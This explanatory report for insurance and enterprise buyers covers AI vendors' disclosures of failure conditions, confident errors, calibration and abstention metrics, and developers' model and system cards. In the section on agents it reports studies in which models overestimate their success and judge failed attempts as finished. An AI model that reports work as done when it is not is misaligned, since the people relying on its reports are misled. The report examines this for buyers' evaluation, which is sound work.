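# What AI vendors disclose to enterprise buyers about failure conditions, and what procurement should demand

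## The documents a buyer receives, and what a confident failure is

A company or public body that buys an AI system receives, or can look up, summaries of test results, instructions, rules of use and a contract. Many AI systems now sold for office work contain a large language model, a program that learned to write by processing huge amounts of text. These models make mistakes, often in the same fluent, assured prose as their correct answers. How often they do so depends on the subject, the kind of input and the software around the model.

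A *failure condition* is a kind of input, task, domain or setting in which a system's error rate rises. Examples may include scanned handwriting and questions about a law that changed last month. A buyer that knows the failure conditions can avoid using the system in them or have a person check its work. Buyers depend on the *developer*, which trains the model, and the *vendor*, which sells a product containing it, to tell them about these conditions. The developer and vendor are sometimes the same firm.

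### From developer to buyer

An insurer might want an assistant for its claims department. Microsoft's *Increasing productivity using a claims copilot* describes this kind of work at the Indian insurer ICICI Lombard. For each health claim, staff had to open 20 or more pages of discharge summaries, laboratory reports and bills, then apply the policy terms and look for fraud. The insurer used Microsoft's text-recognition software and OpenAI's models to create an assistant that speeds this up.

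An insurer that buys such a tool instead of building it may rely on several companies. Shift Technology, for example, sells fraud-detection and claims software to insurers. According to Microsoft's *Shift Technology helps hundreds of insurers fight claims fraud* (2025), Shift runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, extracts text from scanned documents with other Microsoft software, and writes its own prompts (the instructions that accompany each request). Its customers therefore depend on OpenAI as developer, Microsoft as host and Shift as vendor. An insurer can also become a vendor. The German insurer DOMCURA developed a claims platform with Microsoft and a partner firm, uses it to pay qualifying claims in about ten minutes, and now offers it to other insurers (Microsoft, 2026). European insurers still develop most of their AI in-house, but a high proportion of them have bought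 components off the shelf or developed them with outside firms, according to *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority.

Information about errors passes from company to company along with the product, and some of it is lost at each handover. The developer knows the model best but knows the least about the insurance claims it will handle. It can publish the model's scores on legal questions or long documents, but those scores come from its own settings, and it has never seen this insurer's policies. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that current audits mostly examine the model in isolation or treat the finished application as a black box, and that few look at how the parts in between interact.

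A model's settings depend on its host. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists some of the differences, including limits on how much text the model can produce and quantization, which means storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Hosts also choose the default instructions and the amount of randomness in the model's word choice, usually without documenting either, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting hosts that secretly swap in a cheaper model.

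The effect can be large. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ran several open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) at their developers' recommended settings and used the results as a reference for commercial hosts. For GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on 250 science questions, because the limit cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on a test of calling outside software tools, against 37% for the reference. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, though, most hosts matched the reference. Sometimes the cause is a bug. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison relayed Microsoft's explanation that a model had scored low on Azure because old serving software ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason and ran every request at medium. This evidence all concerns open-weight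 models, which many competing hosts serve. It does not show that a proprietary model loses accuracy on Azure, but it is a good reason for a buyer to ask which deployment produced a published score.

The vendor then adds a *harness*, the software around a model (prompts, tools, retrieval, retries) that affects how well it performs. The Decoder reported that when the research group Epoch AI ran the same models through a software-repair benchmark with different harnesses, scores differed by up to 15 percentage points. In a claims assistant, errors can also spread because the parts of the harness feed one another. Suppose the text-recognition step misreads a blurred 7 on an invoice as a 1. That step may have registered the character as doubtful, but if it passes on only the text, the language model receives an ordinary number and writes a confident summary with the wrong sum. Neumann and Singh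 call this compounding a cascade. In their example, which a test of the language model alone would not have caught, an employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed, one component retrieves messages about deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, and the exchange ends in a formal report.

The insurer, at the end of the chain, mainly sees the vendor. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) observe that each party typically knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but generally lacks a view of the whole chain. They also found that explanations of an AI system's decisions become less faithful as the chain gets longer. They did not find this for error figures, but those pass through the same chain and may also become less reliable. The product can also change without anyone at the insurer noticing. Hopkins and colleagues warn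 that an update to an upstream model may break the products that depend on it, and Shift adopts new OpenAI models soon after their release. A card that the insurer read before signing may therefore describe a model that the product no longer uses.

Under EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), insurers are ultimately responsible for the AI systems they use, whether they bought or built them. An insurer that buys a model is therefore responsible for its effect on claims, even though the supplier knows more about the model. EIOPA expects insurers to obtain adequate information from suppliers about a system's limitations. Where a supplier's intellectual property limits what they can learn, they should compensate with measures such as contract clauses, external audits or their own testing.

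### Five kinds of document

A *model card* is a developer's summary of a model's intended use, test results and limits. It is written for anyone considering the model and is not binding by itself. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They pointed out that the electronics industry publishes datasheets on how components perform under different test conditions, and that machine learning had no equivalent. Their proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, which cover details such as the model's version, unsuitable uses, test data and results.

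Above all, Mitchell and colleagues wanted *disaggregated* results, meaning scores broken down by the conditions that might affect them. These conditions were the group of people concerned, the instrument that captured the input (such as a camera) and the environment (such as poor light). They recommended listing each type of error separately, with confidence intervals where possible. One of their sample cards is for a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. An average would have hidden this. A breakdown like this is an *error profile*, which gives a system's error rates by domain, task and type of error. The insurer needs much the same table, with policy types and document types in place of age and sex.

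Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that standards could soon become strict enough to prevent misleading cards. Two pages also can't hold every failure condition of a language model, which can do thousands of things where a smile detector does one. Many developers adopted cards anyway, but *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, found that published cards varied so much in breadth and depth that a reader could hardly tell whether a developer had concealed missing information or didn't have it.

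A *system card* is a longer report on a model as released, covering safety tests, safeguards and capabilities. The developer writes it for customers, researchers and regulators, and it too binds nobody by itself. The term used to have a different meaning. In 2022 Meta used it for an account of how a whole product, with several models inside it, performs a task, and NTIA defined it in much the same way. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards for new models. Google mostly publishes model cards. An insurer should not take the word "system" too literally, because OpenAI's system card covers what OpenAI released, not the claims assistant that a vendor built on top of it.

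*Product documentation* includes the manuals, help pages and notes on known limits that the vendor or host provides for the people who install and use the product. Microsoft's Transparency Notes for its Copilot products are an example, though Sidhpurwala and colleagues regard them as effectively system cards. Product documentation is the most likely place to find a description of the product that the insurer will actually run. Whether it binds the vendor depends largely on whether the contract refers to it.

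An *acceptable use policy* is the developer's statement of what customers may do with a model. It binds customers, usually because a contract incorporates it, as Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers customers who use its Claude models through a cloud host or reseller, and the end users of products that contain them. The policy treats determining the outcome of an insurance claim as a high-risk use. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before the insurer acts on it, and the claimant must be told that AI was involved. Where the law allows, an insurer can pay a claim in full without that review, but it needs the review to pay a reduced amount. These rules don't cover internal summaries. Anthropic may suspend or end a customer's access for breaching the policy.

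This document is awkward for the insurer because it makes the human reviewer responsible for accuracy but contains no figures on where the model tends to err. It can also change after the purchase. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current version, which took effect on November 12, 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, applies to anyone who uses the models for such recommendations.

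The *contract* binds the vendor and the insurer, and its terms determine what the insurer can do when the product fails. Those two are normally the only parties, so a promise the developer made to the vendor does not automatically extend to the insurer.

### Confident failure

A *confident failure* is a wrong output given without any sign of doubt that the user could act on. The definition covers only what reaches the user, not what happens inside the model. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that people read unhedged statements as confident assertions, so a plain sentence such as "The excess on this policy is €500" is a confident failure if the figure is wrong. A flag on a particular figure counts as a sign of doubt, and so does *abstention*, where the system declines to answer or reports that it does not know. A banner under every answer warning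 that AI can make mistakes does not count, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike and so gives a claims handler no reason to check one file before another.

The insurer's staff spend some time dealing with a visible failure, but a confident one can go straight into a decision, because people with limited time check the outputs that look doubtful and pass the ones that look sure. Suppose two assistants each process 1,000 claims and each get 50 wrong. The first flags 100 files as doubtful, including 40 of its errors. Staff have time to check 100 files, so they check those and miss the other ten errors. The second flags nothing, so staff check 100 files at random, find about five errors and miss about 45. Both assistants have a 5% error rate, so a document that gave only that figure would make them look equal.

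Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested the human side of this. They showed bilingual participants hard geography questions along with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. Participants relied on about 65% of the strongly worded answers. They relied even more on plain answers with no marker of certainty at all, and less on hedged ones. Rathi and colleagues then defined a measure that they call overreliance risk:

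overreliance risk = (share of strongly worded answers that people rely on) × (share of strongly worded answers that are wrong)

If 10% of an assistant's assured answers are wrong and staff rely on 65% of them, about 6.5% of its assured answers are errors that somebody acted on. The 65% probably won't carry over to an insurer, because the questions were so hard that participants had little knowledge of their own to fall back on, while a claims handler has the file to hand. The finding that people rely less on hedged answers than on plain assertions seems more likely to carry over. But the same people were more inclined to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English, so an insurer working in several languages cannot assume that one form of warning will work in all of them.

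A buyer therefore needs to know about a system's uncertainty as well as its errors. The general property is *calibration*, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Researchers measure it in several ways.

### Four questions for any document

A buyer can put the same four questions to a model card, a help page or a contract schedule:

1. Does it name the condition under which errors rise?
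2. Does it give the error rate under that condition?
3. Does it say whether the system shows doubt or abstains there?
4. Does it identify the version and setup tested?

If a vendor discloses a failure condition without its rate, the insurer can't tell whether the failure is a nuisance or a reason not to buy. The answer to the third question distinguishes the two assistants with the same 5% error rate. The fourth question is included because hosts, harnesses and updates can all change the result.

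Here is an invented statement of a familiar kind:

> The assistant may produce inaccurate output. Users should verify important information.

It answers none of the four. It is true of every product on the market, and a claims handler who took it seriously would have to check every file, at which point there is little reason to own the assistant. Here is another, also invented:

> In September 2026 we tested version 3.2, with default settings, on 1,600 household claims. It misstated the sum claimed in 24 of 1,200 files with typed invoices (2%) and in 44 of 400 files with handwritten invoices (11%). It marked the sum as uncertain in 13 of those 44 files.

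The failure condition is handwriting, and the error rate is 11%, whereas an average over all the files would have been about 4%. The other 31 errors carried no warning, so roughly 8% of the handwritten files ended in a confident failure. With that information, the insurer can send handwritten invoices to a person and rerun the test on its own files after the next update. It would still want to know how often the assistant marks a correct sum as uncertain, because staff will soon stop looking at the mark if it appears on half of all handwritten files.

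## How confident error is measured

Researchers measure confident failure in two main ways. They can test a system's calibration, or they can let it decline to answer and count its right answers, wrong answers and refusals. Calibration matters most to an insurer that wants to sort its claims and have people check the doubtful ones. The counts matter more when staff see only an answer or a refusal, without a confidence figure.

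### Calibration

A *reliability diagram* is the easiest way to see calibration. The tester groups answers by stated confidence (for example, everything between 80% and 90%) and plots each group as a point, with its average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the system is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the system is overconfident.

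Suppose the claims assistant gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence in every one and gets 70 right. Its diagram has a single point, 20 percentage points below the diagonal. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses a diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

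With only one group, the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20.

The *Brier score* needs no groups:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Each of the 70 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.25. If the assistant had stated 70% confidence for every answer, the score would have been (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) ÷ 100 = 0.21. This is the lowest score that any single figure could give, so overstating or understating confidence would not improve it.

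A system can have a perfect ECE and still be unhelpful. The assistant that assigns 70% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its figures give staff no idea where the 30 errors are. Suppose another assistant assigns 90% to half of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 50% to the other half, of which 25 are right. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is better, at 0.17, and staff who check the 50 doubtful answers will find 25 of the 30 errors. Researchers often measure separately how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The Brier score also improves when the questions are easier, so a buyer should compare Brier scores only between systems that answered the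 same questions.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 commercial models. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model picked one of four options and stated the probability that it was right. Lower scores are better. Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

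Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst model, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's most recent. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated. Their conclusion rests largely on this one small, cheap model, and within each generation the larger model did better. It is still relevant to buyers, because a vendor watching its costs may well choose a small, cheap model. The researchers also report that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is weak because the two models tied at 0.103. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the ranking is of little use for a purchase today.

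All these measures need a figure for the model's confidence. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers with access to these probabilities can compute how sure the model was of its answer. Many commercial interfaces don't provide these probabilities. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) could use them for an open Llama model but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A buyer usually has to ask the model to state its confidence as a number instead.

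That number depends on the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of the overconfidence to models assessing their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a chat model is markedly more confident in an answer when it appears in the conversation as the model's own than when the same answer comes from the user. A vendor's calibration figure therefore applies to the vendor's prompt, and a buyer who words the question differently may get a different figure.

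### Abstention

Suppose two models each face 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 350 wrong, and abstains on 50. Model B gets 550 right and 100 wrong, and abstains on 350.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 60% | 55% | A |
| Net score (right − wrong) | 250 | 450 | B |
| Wrong share of answers given | 350 ÷ 950 = 36.8% | 100 ÷ 650 = 15.4% | B |
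| Wrong share of questions not answered correctly | 350 ÷ 400 = 87.5% | 100 ÷ 450 = 22.2% | B |

If a developer publishes only accuracy, A looks like the better model, even though it gives three and a half times as many wrong answers. Which one an insurer should prefer depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs k and an abstention costs nothing, A is worth 600 − 350k and B is worth 550 − 100k, so A wins only if k is below 0.2. Few claims departments would put the cost that low. But somebody has to do the work when a model abstains. If each abstention costs half of what a right answer is worth, A wins up to k = 0.8.

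The last row of the table is easy to misread. A third model that got 900 questions right and 90 wrong, and abstained on 10, would give fewer wrong answers than B. Yet its figure in that row would be 90%, because it rarely abstains on the few questions it can't answer. A model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible result. Either of the last two rows could be called a *hallucination rate*, so a buyer who sees one quoted should ask the tester for its numerator and denominator.

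The measured abstention rate also depends on what counts as an abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compares a language model grader, which judges replies by their content, with a simple rule that looks for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. For one tested model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the rule counted 1%.

### AA-Omniscience

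The best-known independent test of this kind is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools, so the results don't show how a product performs when it can look things up in the insurer's own policies.

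In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions. The firm dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others and added new ones, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the table's right-minus-wrong measure on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

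incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

which is the last row of the table, with partial answers added to the denominator.

The best models have improved much in a year. At the launch in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. On November 1, 2026, the leaders on version 1.1 were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Those standings do not include Gemini 4 Neon, which Google has released since.

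Buyers can use these figures to calculate how often each model is right and wrong, which is more useful to them. If Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and has a net score of 46, it gets about 22% of the questions wrong, which puts its hallucination rate near 69%. The net score and hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it gets roughly 59% right and 5% wrong, and leaves the rest unanswered or half-answered. The two models differ in the same way as models A and B, but less sharply. Fable 5.1 is the better choice on these questions only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, assuming again that abstaining does no harm.

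The rate can change a lot between releases. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort and on the original version of the test. Accuracy rose by four points at the same time, so OpenAI did not get the improvement merely by making the model refuse more. The 92% means that when GPT-5.6 Sol failed to give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of holding back, not that it was wrong 92% of the time. A low rate can also be misleading. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* standings, 1%, but did not come near the top on net score.

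The test is less helpful for identifying weak domains than its design suggests. Jackson and colleagues found that the top models in the six domains came from three different developers, and advised choosing a model for its intended use rather than by its overall score. But Artificial Analysis colours its chart of domain results by relative rank, from green for the best model in a domain to red for the worst. A model with a green cell for law did better than the others but may still get many legal questions wrong. The chart also uses the net score, which doesn't show whether a low result comes from wrong answers or from questions the model declined to answer for lack of knowledge. An insurer would want separate error rates for law and health.

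As a partial check, a buyer could run the firm's published sample of questions through a vendor's actual deployment and compare the result with the published score. When version 1.1 came out, 86 models scored almost the same on the public questions as on the private ones, with a correlation of 0.991. The comparison will work less well once developers have had time to train on the public questions.

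### What post-training does to confidence

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*, which uses example answers, people's preferences between answers, and problems with checkable solutions. Buyers nearly always get the post-trained version, and several 2026 papers find its confidence less trustworthy than the base model's.

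*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 trivia questions, measuring confidence by token probabilities. The base models gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a confidence of 95% or more. The post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. For one Llama model, expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Confident errors were most common on fairly obscure subjects.

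Those multiples somewhat overstate the harm, because the post-trained models were also near-certain more often when they were right. But their near-certain answers were less reliable. Based on Huang and colleagues' counts, 11–26% of them were wrong, compared with about 3–4% for the base models. When the researchers asked the questions behind these confident errors ten more times, the models repeated the same false answer in 68% of cases.

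They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models themselves rather than to the chat formatting around each question, but their figures are mixed. Without the formatting, three post-trained models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. Yet removing it eliminated about half of the increase for one model, two thirds for another and 85% for the third. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer, since a chat product includes both the post-trained model and the formatting.

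The damage post-training does to calibration matters less because it seems avoidable. The models that Huang and colleagues tested have 7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and on ConfidenceBench the post-trained Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident on all four kinds of question. Moon compared stages of post-training in four families of small open models and found that preference training raised overconfidence by about nine points on multiple-choice questions while accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the confidence figures removed nearly all of the rise. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) worsened a small Qwen model's calibration, and a further round of training on example answers restored it.

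Other work suggests that how well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy depends on how the model was trained and when its confidence is measured. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one Qwen model in three ways on the same mathematics problems. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before it began reasoning was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.32. Its confidence over a finished solution was informative. When the researchers kept only the most confident tenth of its attempts and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered the accuracy of the version trained on example solutions from 59.8% to 54.4%.

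The usual explanation for the overconfidence is that developers train for what tests measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that guesses therefore never scores worse than one that abstains. If that explanation is right, customers who ask for calibration figures may have some influence on what developers train for. A model update can change calibration without changing accuracy, and a buyer who tracks only accuracy won't notice.

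### Telling a model when to abstain

A vendor may propose to reduce confident errors by instructing the assistant to answer only if it is at least 90% sure. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed something similar for benchmarks in *Nature* in 2026, with the threshold and the scoring rule stated in the prompt. According to Moon, the four leading models Kalai's group tried abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

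Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models, which hardly responded to the threshold. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, moving the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise, but even without the line, when it had plenty of room, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

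Larger models do better, though not reliably. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and showed that they do use an internal confidence signal. When the researchers raised or lowered that signal in Google's Gemma 3, the abstention rate ranged from 7% to 67%. GPT-4o also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it followed the threshold only loosely. When its confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced almost no abstentions in Gemma 3 until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

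Encouraging a model to be cautious can also make it give far fewer right answers. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option to abstain and encouraged it to be careful, its wrong answers fell from 36% of all questions to 13%, but its right answers fell from 64% to 30%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%.

Zong and colleagues measure how many right answers a model withholds by making it give its best guess after each abstention. Told to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. With a longer prompt that asked for a confidence figure, stated the points for each outcome and urged truthfulness, it answered 56% of the questions and gave 81% of the answers it would have got right. However, 36% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 22% under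 the simpler instruction.

The vendor can also have the surrounding software, rather than the model, decide whether to answer by comparing a confidence figure with a cut-off. This at least guarantees that a stricter cut-off never lets more answers through. Moon tried this after adjusting the confidence figures on questions with known answers, and at a 50% cut-off it clearly beat instructing the model to abstain. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the result at 75% was worse than declining every question. An insurer that wants such a cut-off should have the vendor set it using the insurer's own claims. If a vendor relies on an instruction instead, the buyer can run the same files at two thresholds to see whether anything changes.

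### Agents and long documents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions with one right answer. But more and more products are *agents*, which carry out tasks in many steps. For agents, the useful test is whether the system can predict its own failures in advance.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three open models to predict their success at tasks in a computer terminal, such as configuring a server, from the task description alone. They then let each model try every task 32 times. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the two much smaller models by 22 and 38. The models lowered their predictions for the harder set, but not by enough, and the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, predicted an 88% chance of success on one task and failed all 32 attempts.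 The study didn't test the leading commercial models, which may predict better.

The models also could not reliably recognise success afterwards. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was. Suvarna and colleagues also had each model pick the most promising of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B. On the easier tasks, GLM-5.2 picked a successful attempt 65% of the time, compared with the 42% expected from a random pick and the 85% a perfect judge would have achieved. An agent's report that it has finished the job is therefore weak evidence that it has.

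A 20-page claims summary may contain hundreds of statements, and a single confidence figure for all of it wouldn't show a claims handler which sum to check. Progress on short questions also doesn't translate directly to long documents. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell by almost half, but Artificial Analysis found that its success on GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, rose only from 27% to 31% of attempts. The two figures measure quite different things, since a GDP.pdf attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion, but the test is closer to what the claims department does.

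Some newer tests check long work directly. In the firm's version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, a task scores zero if the finished document contains a material hallucination, even if it is otherwise complete. MLCR-AA is closer still to the insurer's work, with 60 questions about long, fragmented medical records of the sort that claims staff review. Artificial Analysis passes an answer if at least two of three model judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. Because the result is only pass or fail, an incomplete answer that flagged its gaps can fail just as one that gave no warning does.

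## What developers' model cards and system cards report about errors

Outside testers produced most of the figures in the previous section. Developers also test their models before release and publish some of the results in a model card or system card. An insurer will find only a few parts of these documents useful, mainly those on factual accuracy, honesty about finished work, and professional tasks.

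### Factual accuracy

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI measured how often a response contained any error, which it calls the response-level hallucination rate, and how often the model repeated the error the user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings. The rates appear only in a chart. OpenAI warns that they are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose conversations that tend to produce hallucinations.

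A buyer can conclude that Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on questions that earlier models got wrong, but not how often Astra will be wrong on insurance claims. Even the comparison between the two models may overstate Astra's advantage. If two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, with only 20 errors in common, the second will fail just 20 questions on a test made up of the first model's 100 errors, although they are equally accurate. OpenAI makes a similar point about its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), where it expects older models to do badly because the prompts were written to defeat them. It does not specify how many of the flagged conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader can't judge how much this skews the comparison with Astra.

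The test is also limited to errors that a user noticed and reported, so it misses confident failures that users don't catch. If a claims handler accepts a wrong policy date because it looks right, nobody reports it, and the error never enters the test.

OpenAI has kept using the test in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, and in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. A buyer choosing between these models should compare figures within one document where possible, because OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and so may differ from those published at launch.

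A year earlier, an addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 card gave simpler numbers for two versions of the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The August 2025 version had an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49%. The October 2025 version did slightly worse, at 44% and 52%. Each pair adds up to about 95%, which suggests that OpenAI counted wrong answers as a share of all questions and that the model abstained on only 4–5% of them. If so, the same August results would give a hallucination rate of 52% as a share of the questions the model answered, or 91% under the definition that Artificial Analysis uses, which leaves correct answers out of the denominator.

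Anthropic's main figure on errors is a net score of 0.57, reported in section 6.5.1 of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It comes from a closed-book test on 41 topics, in which the model answers from memory. If the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the model could have got anywhere from 57% right and none wrong to 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. A buyer can't tell from the score alone whether the model gave no wrong answers or got about one question in five wrong. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by publishing accuracy alongside the net score for its own test.

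Anthropic adds that the new model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. As with models A and B in the previous section, whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the buyer. A net score weights right and wrong answers equally, so it can rise even when an insurer is worse off because wrong answers harm it more than right ones help it.

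The section shows no results by topic. An average over 41 topics could hide one in which wrong answers outnumber right ones, and the insurer could not tell whether that topic was insurance law.

Some statements about accuracy give the direction of a change but not its size. In the summary of its Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. That could mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%. At a 20% rate, a person would still need to check nearly everything the model wrote.

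Google's model cards tend to be shorter. The November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro listed hallucinations as a general limitation of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), along with occasional slowness and timeouts. It reported 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's question set. The accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 27.9% of questions the model answered incorrectly and how many it declined to answer.

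Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, also published accuracy on SimpleQA for Kimi K2 in July 2025, at 31%. Its technical report was more specific about limits than Google's card. Moonshot warned that the model could write far too much when a task needed hard reasoning or a software tool's definition was unclear, and that its output might then break off or its request to the tool might be incomplete. It also warned that turning on tools unnecessarily could make some results worse. Moonshot didn't give rates for these failures, but a vendor that knows about them can at least test for them. Google and Moonshot have both released newer models, so these two documents illustrate styles of disclosure but don't show how the current products perform.

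### A calibration curve from 2023

None of these figures measures calibration. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does report calibration, for a subset of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. It gives a reliability diagram for each of two versions of the model, with an expected calibration error of 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. Customers got the post-trained model, so OpenAI published evidence that its product was less well calibrated than the base model.

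The hallucinations section of the GPT-6 Astra card has no diagram like GPT-4's. It reports the two error measures for flagged conversations but not how confident the model was. Results from a 2026 version of the GPT-4 diagram wouldn't transfer directly to claims handling, because picking one of four options is a different task from summarising a medical file. The diagram would still help an insurer that hopes to send only doubtful files to its staff. If a model's confidence is badly off even on exam questions, that plan needs a lot of testing before the insurer relies on it.

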